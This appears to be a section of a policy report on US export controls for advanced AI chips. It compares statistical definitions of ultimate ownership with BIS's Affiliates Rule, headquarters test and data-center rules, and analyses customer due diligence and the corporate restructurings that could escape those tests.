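In the preceding section's example, P owns 60 percent of A, A owns 55 percent of B, and B owns 30 percent of C, the Irish data center operator. Q, which is unrelated to P, owns another 20 percent of C. If every share carries one vote, A and B are P's subsidiaries. C is P's associate because it is B's associate, and it is also Q's associate. The framework does not add Q's stake to B's, unlike the Affiliates Rule's link-by-link test, which added them to reach exactly 50 percent.

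The OECD allows two simpler methods for countries that cannot apply the full framework. One is the multiplication method with a 10 percent threshold. P's multiplied share of C is 9.9 percent, so C falls just outside the relationship. If B held 31 percent of C, P's share would be 10.2 percent and C would fall within it.

In the other method, "direct influence/indirect control", the first link can be as low as 10 percent, but every later link must be above 50 percent. C is again unrelated to P, because the last link is only 30 percent.

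| Investor | OECD framework | Multiplication | Direct influence/indirect control |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | C is an associate | Unrelated (9.9%) | Unrelated |
| A | C is an associate | Related (16.5%) | Unrelated |
| B | C is an associate | Related (30%) | Related |
| Q | C is an associate | Related (20%) | Related |

If P lent C money, one country could record the loan as direct investment while another, using a permitted alternative to the full framework, did not. The OECD asks countries that use an alternative to disclose it and to move toward the full framework.

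Multiplying ownership shares can exclude companies that count as related under the framework and include companies that don't. In the earlier chain of four 51 percent links, the top owner's multiplied share of the last company is only 6.8 percent, so the two would be classed as unrelated. If an investor has 40 percent of a company that has 40 percent of another, its multiplied share of the last company is 16 percent. The two would be classed as related, although the investor's influence is too weak for that under the framework.

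The statisticians' preferred framework and the US export rules therefore both use a test of each ownership link instead of multiplying percentages along the chain. The main difference is that the export rules have no equivalent of an associate. In the earlier cross-holdings example, P's 40 percent stakes in X and Y did not make either company a covered affiliate under the export rules, but both companies are P's associates in the statistics.

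### Finding the ultimate investor

The immediate investor's country is often a poor indicator of where an investment comes from. Suppose A is in Singapore, B is in the Netherlands, and C's shares are worth $100 million. Irish statistics by immediate investor would show $30 million from the Netherlands, for B's stake, and $20 million from China, for Q's.

American figures have the same problem. In BEA's data for 2010, investment in the United States from Luxembourg, Switzerland and the Netherlands was much larger when classified by immediate foreign parent than by ultimate owner, because companies based elsewhere were channeling money through these financial centers. Investment from several Middle Eastern countries was larger when classified by ultimate owner.

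The OECD's *Disaggregation by geography and by industry* recommends that countries also publish inward investment broken down by the ultimate investor's economy. Statisticians look for the "ultimate controlling parent" by following links of more than 50 percent of the votes up the ownership chain until they reach a person, household or company that no other company controls. They use two methods, which differ in where they begin.

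The proportional ownership method starts with each direct investor. B's chain leads through A to P. If nobody controls Q, it is its own ultimate investor, and Ireland would attribute the whole $50 million to China. The percentages above B don't affect the amount, so all $30 million of B's stake counts as Chinese, although P's economic share of C is worth only $9.9 million.

The "winner takes all" method starts at C and goes no further, because nobody has more than 50 percent of C. The OECD says such a company may count as its own ultimate controlling parent. Ireland would then appear to be the source of foreign investment in Ireland, and the OECD warns that this can overstate "round-tripping", in which money leaves a country and returns as foreign investment. If the other half of C belonged to many small investors, a statistician could also leave the investment unallocated. Some might instead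 use the country of whoever controls the largest foreign investor, which would lead through B to P and so to China.

In its manual, the IMF prefers winner takes all but accepts proportional ownership. In the OECD's view, winner takes all better reflects who makes production decisions, while proportional ownership better reflects who bears the risks and receives the rewards. The OECD also warns that winner takes all can miss countries that tend to invest through minority stakes, which it says could matter if those countries are of interest for national security.

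BEA calls the top owner the "ultimate beneficial owner". Its glossary entry *Ultimate beneficial owner (UBO)* identifies this owner by starting with the foreign parent and moving up through owners of more than 50 percent. This resembles the proportional ownership method. If C were in Ohio, B would be a foreign parent and P would be the ultimate beneficial owner behind B's stake.

Under the 2003 text of its regulations, BEA also treated people as owners if they gave up their shares through a trust, proxy or power of attorney as part of a scheme to avoid reporting. BIS has no similar clause for ultimate parents.

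An IMF paper on the American definition notes that technology often passes between the ultimate investor and the company receiving the investment. This is one reason to trace the ultimate investor, and it is close to BIS's concern. The paper describes the immediate investor's country as often irrelevant, especially when that investor is only a conduit for money.

### Where the export rules draw the line differently

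The table compares the statistical definitions with the two US ownership tests.

| | Balance-of-payments statistics | Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Votes | Probably equity | Not defined |
| Threshold | 10% for influence; more than 50% for control | 50% or more | Not defined |
| 50-50 joint venture | An associate of each partner | Covered if either partner is listed | Unclear |
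| Unrelated owners | Generally kept separate | Added together if listed | Not addressed |
| Owner's location | Residence | Does not matter | Headquarters |
| Purpose | Measuring investment | Stopping diversion to listed companies | Keeping chips from groups based in restricted countries |

Statisticians treat a joint venture as a subsidiary only when one partner has more than half the votes, so a single vote can determine how it is classified.

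Statisticians normally combine investors only if they are resident in the same economy and are either members of a family or already in a direct investment relationship. P and Q do not qualify. But the OECD makes an exception when it looks for the ultimate investing economy of a company with several equal owners. If three investors each own a third and two are from the same country, it recommends attributing the company to that country, even if the two have no other connection.

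If two unlisted Chinese groups each owned a third of a German data center operator, China would be the operator's ultimate investing economy in balance-of-payments statistics. The operator would have no Chinese parent under the headquarters test if that test requires majority ownership. The statistical classification would suit export controls if the Chinese government could direct both groups, but not if the groups were commercial rivals that never voted together.

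A larger difference from export controls is how the statistics assign a company's location. A company is resident in the economy with which it has its strongest economic connection, usually one where it has operated, or intends to operate, for at least a year. If a company has little or no physical presence anywhere, statisticians use its legal domicile. A holding company with a Cayman Islands address and no staff is therefore resident in the Cayman Islands, even if its managers work in Beijing.

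The OECD tells statisticians to look past such a company for the real owner above it. This works when someone holds a majority. Many Chinese technology groups have a Cayman company at the top and no majority shareholder, so there may be no such owner to find. In that case, the OECD's guidance does not tell statisticians to use the managers' location. The BEA (2018) survey form similarly asks for a foreign parent's country of incorporation, which is probably not enough for the headquarters test.

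Investment funds raise the same problem. The OECD attributes a fund's investments to the country where the fund is resident, even if its manager is elsewhere. A Luxembourg fund managed from Beijing would count as a Luxembourg investor, but it would have a Chinese parent if the headquarters test depends on control.

Statisticians treat a foreign branch as a separate unit if it does substantial business and has its own accounts, because they need to measure activity in each country. But for export controls, BIS treats the branch as part of the company that owns it.

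Mistakes also matter less in the statistics than in export controls. An error about one small company barely changes a national total, and statisticians can leave a difficult case unallocated. But an exporter with an order from that company has to decide whether to apply for a license.

### How chips sent to a subsidiary appear

Suppose Lanhai gives its Singaporean subsidiary $60 million of new capital, and the subsidiary spends it on 2,000 H100s from an American supplier. Chinese statistics record a $60 million direct investment in Singapore, while American statistics record an export of goods to Singapore because the buyer is resident there.

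The totals don't show that the two entries are connected. China's direct investment figure would be the same if the subsidiary had bought an office building instead of chips, and so would America's export figure if a Singaporean family had owned the buyer. An analyst who noticed both figures rising might suspect that Chinese money was paying for the chips, but would need company records to prove it.

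The result changes if Lanhai owns the servers and pays a Singaporean data center to house them. *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the IMF's new manual, assigns investment in such equipment to the economy of its owner. China would therefore record the investment in the servers and count their chips among its assets, even though they are in Singapore. Singapore would record an export of hosting services to China.

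### How rented computing power appears

Statisticians record cloud computing as a service. If a laboratory in Beijing rents 1,000 H100s from a Japanese data center, the rental counts as a Japanese export of computer services to China. It is not direct investment, because the laboratory has no votes in the company that owns the data center.

However, a long rental can count as ownership. The IMF draft treats a customer as the economic owner of a server if the customer has a long-term contract for dedicated access and bears the operating risk. Statisticians then record the contract as a financial lease. This is the closest they come to BIS's question of whose computing power it is, but they assign ownership based on risk rather than use. A customer that rented the same amount of computing power by the hour would not be the owner, even if it used the chips all year.

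It can also be hard to tell which country supplied the service. The IMF's *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft, gives an example in which customers in Country A pay 100 to a cloud company's headquarters in Country C. A subsidiary in Country B runs the data center and receives 60 from headquarters to cover its costs.

Ideally, Country A, where the customers are, would record an import of 100 from Country B, where the computing takes place, and Country B would record 40 of income going to the data center's parent in Country C. In practice, the draft recommends following the payments, so Country A records an import of 100 from Country C, and Country C records an import of 60 from Country B. Country A's trade figures therefore don't show that the computing took place in Country B.

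The draft prefers this method because cloud companies move work between sites and may not know where a particular job ran. Billing can also involve another country, since several cloud companies send their invoices from Luxembourg but have their headquarters elsewhere. If customers instead pay a local subsidiary that runs a local data center, the statistics record no international trade in computing, though they do record any dividends paid to the foreign parent.

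The IMF draft considers attributing the service to the cloud company's headquarters, which usually bears the risks and rewards of the contract. The draft calls this idea conceptually appealing but notes that it departs from the principle of residence. BIS needs to know the customer's headquarters, and this approach would identify only the seller's.

If a company buys an application that runs on somebody else's cloud, the draft attributes the purchase to the country of the application's seller. The data center that runs the application may not appear in the customer's figures.

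American data on cloud services are improving but remain broad. The share of cloud computing and data storage in US exports of computer services rose from 4 percent in 2006 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the IMF draft. BEA collects the two services together, so the total combines sales to a company training a model with sales to one storing photographs. When BEA asked multinational companies about cloud sales, few answered. Some of those that did were not cloud providers, and reported revenue they thought their own use of the cloud had helped to produce.

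Investment data therefore do not record who uses a data center's computing power. Suppose an American company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents every chip to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing laboratory. The statistics would record direct investment from the United States and exports of computer services from Malaysia to Singapore, but China would not appear in either figure. The Remote Access Rule, by contrast, would take the customer's Chinese ultimate parent into account.

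The statistics also measure dollars instead of TPP, and the computing power a dollar buys depends on the chip and the contract. An exporter could not look up a particular customer in the data, because statistical agencies have to protect companies' confidential information. BIS could still use the totals to look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in computer services sold to a small financial center.

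### Whether BIS could borrow the definition

The statistical definition of an ultimate owner would fill some of the gaps in the term "ultimate parent". An exporter using it would know which links to follow and when to stop. Because the definition is based on votes, Lanhai would be the parent of the Irish company in which it has most of the votes. The ultimate owner can also be a person, so statisticians would attribute a Singaporean business to China if it belonged directly to someone living in Shanghai.

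A definition based on majority votes would also fit BIS's use of "majority-owned" in its licensing policy for advanced chips. It would be familiar to many companies, since foreign-owned businesses in the United States already identify their ultimate beneficial owners for BEA.

BIS should not copy BEA's version, though. BEA starts with the foreign parent, which may hold as little as 10 percent of the votes. Applied to chips, this approach could give a German company a Chinese ultimate owner because of one 10 percent shareholder. The OECD's winner-takes-all method is more suitable because it starts with the company itself and requires a majority at every link.

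But a majority test would miss a Chinese group that picks the board with a minority of the votes, and statisticians deliberately ignore evidence of such control when they apply their thresholds. A group could also escape the test by selling shares until it held exactly 50 percent, while still running the business. BIS would probably not accept these gaps, since it wants data centers to check control as well as ownership.

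The OECD's solutions for equally owned companies show how far its needs differ from BIS's. If statisticians cannot tell which partner is dominant, they may assign the whole investment to the country that already has more investment in the host economy, because a wrong choice would cause a smaller relative error in the totals. Under export controls, this would mean that a Chinese-American joint venture in Germany could buy chips more easily because other American companies had invested heavily there. The OECD also suggests using annual reports and other evidence to find the partner with the greatest influence, which would suit BIS better but is effectively a control test.

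The statistical definition would work best as a minimum. BIS could treat a company as a parent if it holds more than 50 percent of the votes at each link in the ownership chain, and treat the top company as headquartered where its senior managers work. For smaller stakes, BIS could add a rebuttable presumption of control like the one in its antiboycott rules.

This would settle most ordinary cases, since the OECD notes that wholly owned and majority-owned companies are very common in direct investment. It would not settle C's case if an Irish family had the other half of the votes, because nobody would have a majority. Under the antiboycott rule for holders of 25 percent or more, the family, not P, would be presumed to control C, because the family's stake is larger than B's. If B nevertheless appointed C's managers under a private agreement, BIS would need to see that agreement to determine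 correctly who controls C.

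## Finding out who owns a customer, and how ownership is restructured

A chip supplier that receives an order usually starts with a company name, a delivery address and perhaps a website. The ownership tests depend on facts such as who owns the customer's shareholders and where the ultimate parent's managers work. Much of this information is private. It can also change, so a customer that passed a check in March may have different owners in June.

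### Strict liability and knowledge

How much a supplier has to find out about a customer's owners depends partly on what makes a sale illegal. Under the Affiliates Rule, the customer's ownership is enough to make it illegal, so a supplier that searched carefully and found nothing would still be liable. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, a large sum for a shipment of AI chips. Criminal penalties require a willful violation.

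The data center control in § 744.24 applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center above the computing threshold. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case. BIS can infer that awareness if a supplier consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) notes that BIS based several warnings to the chip industry on this definition. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions. But if a data center lies convincingly about its customers, the supplier probably has a defense it would not have under the Affiliates Rule.

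It is unclear whether the headquarters test depends on what the supplier knows. Section 744.23 depends on the supplier's knowledge, while the license requirements in § 742.6 generally do not, and law firms cite different sections for the test. The difference would matter to a supplier whose customer had lied about its parent.

### Red Flag 29

BIS publishes a numbered list of "red flags", or warning signs that a sale may be illegal. The Affiliates Rule added Red Flag 29, which applies when a seller knows that a listed company has a stake in its customer but doesn't know the size of the stake.

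Suppose a supplier of network switches reads that a listed Chinese company has invested in one of its customers, a Thai cloud company. The stake could be 5 percent or 60 percent. According to the Federal Register text, the supplier has "an affirmative duty to determine the percentage of ownership". If it can't, it must treat the Thai company like the listed owner and obtain any license it would need to supply that owner, unless an exception applies. BIS explains that listed companies might hide the size of their stakes to evade the rule.

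In the license application, the supplier names the listed owners, describes its research and explains why it could not determine the ownership percentage. In the rule, BIS tells applicants to write "Affiliates rule" on the form, but in guidance summarized by ArentFox Schiff, it tells them to write "50 percent ownership rule".

Red Flag 29 covers owners on the Entity List and the MEU List but does not mention owners on the SDN List. A seller that knows of an SDN owner still faces strict liability under the Affiliates Rule, and an American seller must also comply with OFAC's 50 percent rule.

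The duty begins only when the seller knows about a listed owner, so a seller that doesn't read the news may have less work to do than one that does. BIS tries to limit this advantage by telling exporters that they are responsible for knowing who owns every foreign company in a transaction.

### Whether Red Flag 29 applies during the suspension

Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that BIS stayed all of the Affiliates Rule's amendments, which conflicts with Crowell & Moring's view that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues.

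The suspension notice supports Baker McKenzie's reading. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stayed the amendments to five parts of the EAR, including part 732, and wrote that it was suspending "all changes" made by the rule. Red Flag 29, which is in a supplement to part 732, was one of those changes, and BIS made no exception for it. Crowell & Moring's own summary of the 2026 extension also lists part 732 among the parts affected.

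Red Flag 29 therefore does not apply on 6 December 2026. Record-keeping duties continue, as Crowell & Moring says, because those in part 762 predate the rule.

For now, the Thai company's supplier does not have to find out the ownership percentage, but it can't ignore the listed owner because, as Blank Rome notes, BIS's older warnings about diversion still apply. If the switches are due for delivery after 10 January, the supplier would be wise to ask about the percentage before signing the contract.

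### The May 2025 guidance for chip sellers

On 13 May 2025, the day it promised to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The guidance lists 11 new red flags and seven checks for companies selling advanced chips. Skipping a check isn't itself a violation, but BIS could later use it as evidence that a supplier had avoided learning the facts.

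One red flag is that the supplier can't determine whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or that the customer won't say. Another is that a company renting out computing power can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Other red flags suggest that the customer may have been set up just to buy chips. For example, it received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the chip controls began, or its address is a virtual office. BIS also recommends checking whether the customer was incorporated after October 2022.

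BIS suggests that suppliers ask each new customer for a business license and a signed certification that includes the location of its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters. If someone else will use the chips, BIS suggests asking for the same information about that user. It also recommends visiting the data center or hiring an independent auditor to check the customer's answers.

The questions about rented computing power had gaps. A data center renting to a Beijing laboratory's Singaporean subsidiary could truthfully confirm that it had no users headquartered in China, because the subsidiary itself is not headquartered there. BIS also suggested that data centers attest that they were not giving access for training AI models to companies headquartered in D:5 countries, but this attestation did not cover customers that only ran finished models.

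BIS told suppliers to look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. The threshold BIS adopted in November 2026, 12 million TPP, can be reached with far less power. By the National Law Review's calculation, 95 servers with eight H100s each exceed it. Each server draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so all 95 would need about 1 megawatt before cooling. A supplier that still uses 10 megawatts as its cutoff could overlook a data center well above the new threshold.

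The guidance was also narrower than the new control because it concerned AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the provisions it cited, suppliers needed a license only if they knew of such a use. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they had not violated the EAR.

### Asking for the data center's own checks

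Note 3 to § 744.24 gives suppliers a much stronger reason to follow some of this advice. The National Law Review quotes BIS as expecting the supplier to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about how the data center checks its customers. The supplier collects the results of those checks, including what the data center learned about ownership and control. According to the National Law Review's other article on the rule, the supplier also keeps records of the results.

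If the data center will not or cannot provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge. The supplier must then resolve the doubt some other way or obtain a license. This largely reverses the burden of proof, since BIS would otherwise have to show what the supplier knew.

Suppose a data center operator in Frankfurt orders 500 H100s but says its contracts prevent it from disclosing who owns its customers. The customers may all be German hospitals, but the supplier can't rely on that without evidence. An independent auditor might be able to confirm, without revealing any names, that no customer has Chinese owners, though BIS would still have to accept the audit.

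If some customers have Chinese owners, the supplier needs to know how much computing power those customers use, not just who owns them, because a Chinese-owned customer with 20 chips does not put the data center above the threshold.

The same duty can apply to a foreign company that builds the chips into servers. Foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content are often outside the EAR, but Holland & Knight notes that companies can't rely on this exemption if they have reason to know a data center will use the product in a way § 744.24 restricts.

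According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, data centers and foreign chip factories must also check their customers' ownership. A data center usually has better access to this information than the chip supplier, because it bills its customers and can put disclosure terms in their contracts. But it also has a reason not to check thoroughly, because it could lose a customer by doing so.

### What company registers show

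Company registers can confirm some of a customer's answers. The table covers private companies in four places where groups often set up subsidiaries or holding companies.

| Place | What the public can usually see | What is not generally public |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shareholders and their holdings, for a small fee | A register of people and companies that control the company or hold more than 25% |
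| Hong Kong | Shareholders, in the company's annual return | A similar register, which the company keeps for law enforcement |
| British Virgin Islands | Directors' names, on request | Shareholders, unless the company chooses to publish them, and the people behind them |
| Cayman Islands | Directors' names, on request | Shareholders and the people behind them |

The Cayman Islands lets some people with a legitimate interest apply for information about a company's owners. The system is mainly meant to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, so an exporter checking a customer might not qualify.

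Suppose a Singaporean data center company belongs to a Hong Kong company, which belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands. A supplier can trace ownership as far as the British Virgin Islands company in an afternoon, but can't see who owns that company. It can refuse to ship until the customer provides certified copies of the company's shareholder register, though the register may show only a nominee.

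A supplier with access to the private registers in Singapore and Hong Kong could still miss a covered affiliate because of the registers' 25 percent threshold. If three unrelated listed companies each hold 17 percent of a customer, they hold 51 percent together, but no single stake is large enough to put its holder in the register. The ordinary shareholder list would be more useful in this case, as long as the three companies hold their shares directly.

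Registers can also be out of date. A Hong Kong annual return lists the shareholders as of a particular date, and many of them may have sold their shares by the time an exporter reads it.

Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that exporters must trace a customer's ownership up to the ultimate owners to comply with the Affiliates Rule. When customers use companies in the British Virgin Islands or the Cayman Islands, this tracing relies heavily on documents the customers provide.

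### How many companies the 50 percent test adds

In its comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) estimated that the Affiliates Rule adds "thousands – and possibly tens of thousands" of companies to those already restricted. The association, whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, opposed the rule in its current form. It did not explain how it made the estimate, but it reported more than 3,000 parties on the Entity List, 400 on the MEU List and more than 13,000 on the SDN List under the relevant programs.

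The figure seems plausible, though including the SDN List overstates the effect on American exporters. OFAC's rule already covers companies at least half owned by people on that list, so the new restrictions for Americans come mainly from the roughly 3,400 parties on the other two lists. If each had three foreign affiliates that met the threshold, the new rule would add about 10,000 companies. Inspur Group had at least six subsidiaries important enough for BIS to list by name, but many other parties on the Entity List are individuals or small trading firms that may own no other companies.

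This number is much larger than BIS's estimate of 245 extra license applications a year, partly because most affiliates may never order American goods.

### Industry's objections and BIS's answer

Besides pointing to exporters' existing OFAC checks, BIS said it might publish guidance identifying some covered affiliates, or add them to the Entity List.

The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that OFAC's rules mainly bind Americans, while the EAR also apply to American goods abroad. A Malaysian reseller that never had to screen its customers for OFAC would have to start doing so for BIS. The association expects some foreign manufacturers to replace American parts rather than screen customers, particularly ordinary parts they can easily buy elsewhere. The risk is real for simple electronics but smaller for the best AI chips, which have few close substitutes.

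The association's strongest objection concerns data quality. Screening firms use different sources, so one could clear a customer that another flags. Their products were also unlikely to add up the stakes of several listed owners, a total exporters need in order to apply aggregation. Under strict liability, an exporter could face a penalty because it chose the wrong data provider. The association asked BIS to help screening firms align their lists and to say how often exporters should recheck customers.

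It also warned that investigating whether a customer is a military end user may count as espionage in some countries. BIS can use American intelligence to find out, but a company may have only local employees, who could be arrested for asking.

As an alternative, the association preferred to apply the 50 percent test only when BIS has evidence that a listed company is diverting goods to or through its affiliates. This would greatly reduce the number of checks, but BIS would again have to find the diversion first, and the Affiliates Rule was supposed to avoid that delay.

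### Cutting a stake to just below half

A listed company stays on the Entity List until BIS removes it, but the Semiconductor Industry Association points out that a covered affiliate can escape the restrictions by changing its owners. For example, if a listed company owns 60 percent of a subsidiary and sells 11 percentage points to unrestricted investors, its stake falls to 49 percent, below the threshold.

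The subsidiary can also issue new shares to other investors. If the listed company owns a fraction e of the subsidiary, and the new shares equal a fraction n of the existing ones, its stake falls to:

e / (1 + n)

If a listed company owns a fraction e of a subsidiary's shares, its stake falls below half when the subsidiary issues more than 2e − 1 new shares to others for each existing share. A subsidiary that is 60 percent owned must therefore increase its number of shares by more than 20 percent, and a wholly owned one must more than double it. The new shares can carry fewer votes, so the listed company need not lose control.

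A large group can take its subsidiaries out of the rule more cheaply by selling part of a holding company that owns them. If a listed company owns 51 percent of a holding company with ten wholly owned subsidiaries, and sells 2 percentage points of the holding company, the rule no longer covers any of the ten. The sale does not help if the buyer is also a listed company.

Sanctions provide evidence that owners will cut their stakes to escape restrictions. In 2018 OFAC sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and several of his companies, including the energy and metals group EN+. It lifted the sanctions on EN+ in January 2019 after Deripaska agreed to reduce his stake from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent. OFAC also limited his share of the votes to 35 percent and required a majority of independent directors on the board, evidently because it thought a smaller stake alone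 would not show that he had given up control.

EN+ was on the SDN List by name, so it needed OFAC's approval to be removed. A covered affiliate needs no such approval to leave the scope of the Affiliates Rule. BIS could still list the affiliate individually, but that would require another committee decision.

Owners can also transfer shares to someone close to them. The European Union sanctioned the Russian steel magnate Alexei Mordashov on 28 February 2022, and he transferred a controlling stake in the gold producer Nordgold to his partner, Marina Mordashova, the same day. The United States reached Nordgold despite the transfer by sanctioning the company, Mordashov and Mordashova by name in June, three months later.

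A company facing export restrictions has less reason to go this far, because it loses access to American goods rather than to all its assets. It might prefer to find another supplier. But selling a few percent of the shares could seem worthwhile to a data center business that depends on Nvidia chips.

For those chips, though, a Chinese group that still picks the board gains from the sale only if the headquarters test requires a majority owner.

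### Spin-offs

In a spin-off, a company makes one of its businesses a separate company, often by giving shares in the new company to its own shareholders. The former parent may then own none of the new company, although the same people own both.

Suppose Lanhai, the imaginary listed company in Shanghai, does this with a wholly owned data center company in Germany. Lanhai's founder, who lives in Shanghai and is not on any list, owns 40 percent of both companies afterward. The German company is no longer a covered affiliate. If its managers run it from Germany and no company controls it, it may have no Chinese ultimate parent either, because the headquarters test refers to a parent company, not a person.

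If the German company rented computing power from another data center, the checks in Note 3 would reveal the founder's stake. The stake would alert the supplier, but it might not be enough to require a license, since § 744.24 also refers to a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. BIS has said it is concerned about spin-offs, so a supplier should expect it to look closely at who really runs the new company.

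If Lanhai itself keeps using the chips after the spin-off, the German company is providing computing power to a Shanghai company, and its supplier needs a license once Lanhai's use passes 12 million TPP. BIS reads § 744.23 as also requiring a license if Lanhai uses more than half of the data center.

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows why regulators worry about spin-offs. It separated from the Chinese games company 7Road in 2023 and became a major buyer of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of the chips, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. The newspaper said the Singapore police were also investigating Megaspeed.

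These reports described investigations, not findings that Megaspeed had broken the law. Nvidia said that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

If Nvidia is right about Megaspeed's shareholders, neither ownership test would normally cover the company. Sending Megaspeed's chips to China without a license would still be illegal, whoever owned it. Whether Megaspeed could legally rent the chips to Chinese customers in 2025 depends partly on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule. From November 2026, the threshold in § 744.24 would apply to Megaspeed's data centers regardless of the company's history or shareholders.

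### Moving the headquarters

A Chinese company can also try to fall outside the headquarters test by moving its senior managers abroad, instead of just registering a holding company there.

The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, began in China, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its Chinese staff. In December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion and said that no Chinese ownership would remain. China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026, and in April the Chinese government prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it.

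Manus relied on other companies' AI models, so it was probably more interested in American investors and customers than in buying chips. But its move to Singapore shows how the headquarters test would apply to a company that did want chips. Before the move, because its headquarters was in China, Manus would have needed a license for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. Afterward, the test would no longer apply if its senior managers actually worked in Singapore and it had no Chinese parent. Neither the founders' nationality nor minority stakes held by Chinese investors would matter.

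Under the new requirement, Manus needs a license for chips going to Singapore, as most other buyers do. It would have been exempt if it had an American parent.

China's decision to block the sale complicates the headquarters test. BIS uses a company's headquarters as a sign of which government might get access to its chips, but the Chinese government still had enough influence over a company that had moved to Singapore to stop its sale to an American buyer. The government may have less influence over how such a company uses its equipment each day.

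The next table compares the three moves for Lanhai's German data center company. It assumes that the Affiliates Rule is back in effect, that Lanhai is still on the Entity List, and that Lanhai uses more than 12 million TPP of the company's computing power.

| Lanhai's move | Affiliates Rule | Headquarters test for the German company | Limit on remote access in § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its stake to 49% but still picks the board | Defeated | Applies if control is enough | Applies |
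| Gives all its shares in the German company to its own shareholders | Defeated, unless listed shareholders hold half | Probably defeated if no Chinese company controls it | Applies |
| Moves its own headquarters to Singapore and has no Chinese parent | Applies | Defeated if the move is real | Defeated if the move is real |

Lanhai could combine a spin-off with a move to Singapore, which might avoid all three tests. Lanhai's own presence on the Entity List would still be a problem if it took part in buying the chips, and BIS could also list the German company.

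None of these moves avoids the license requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and the three other countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added in November 2026. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the Remote Access Rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls on the whole country.
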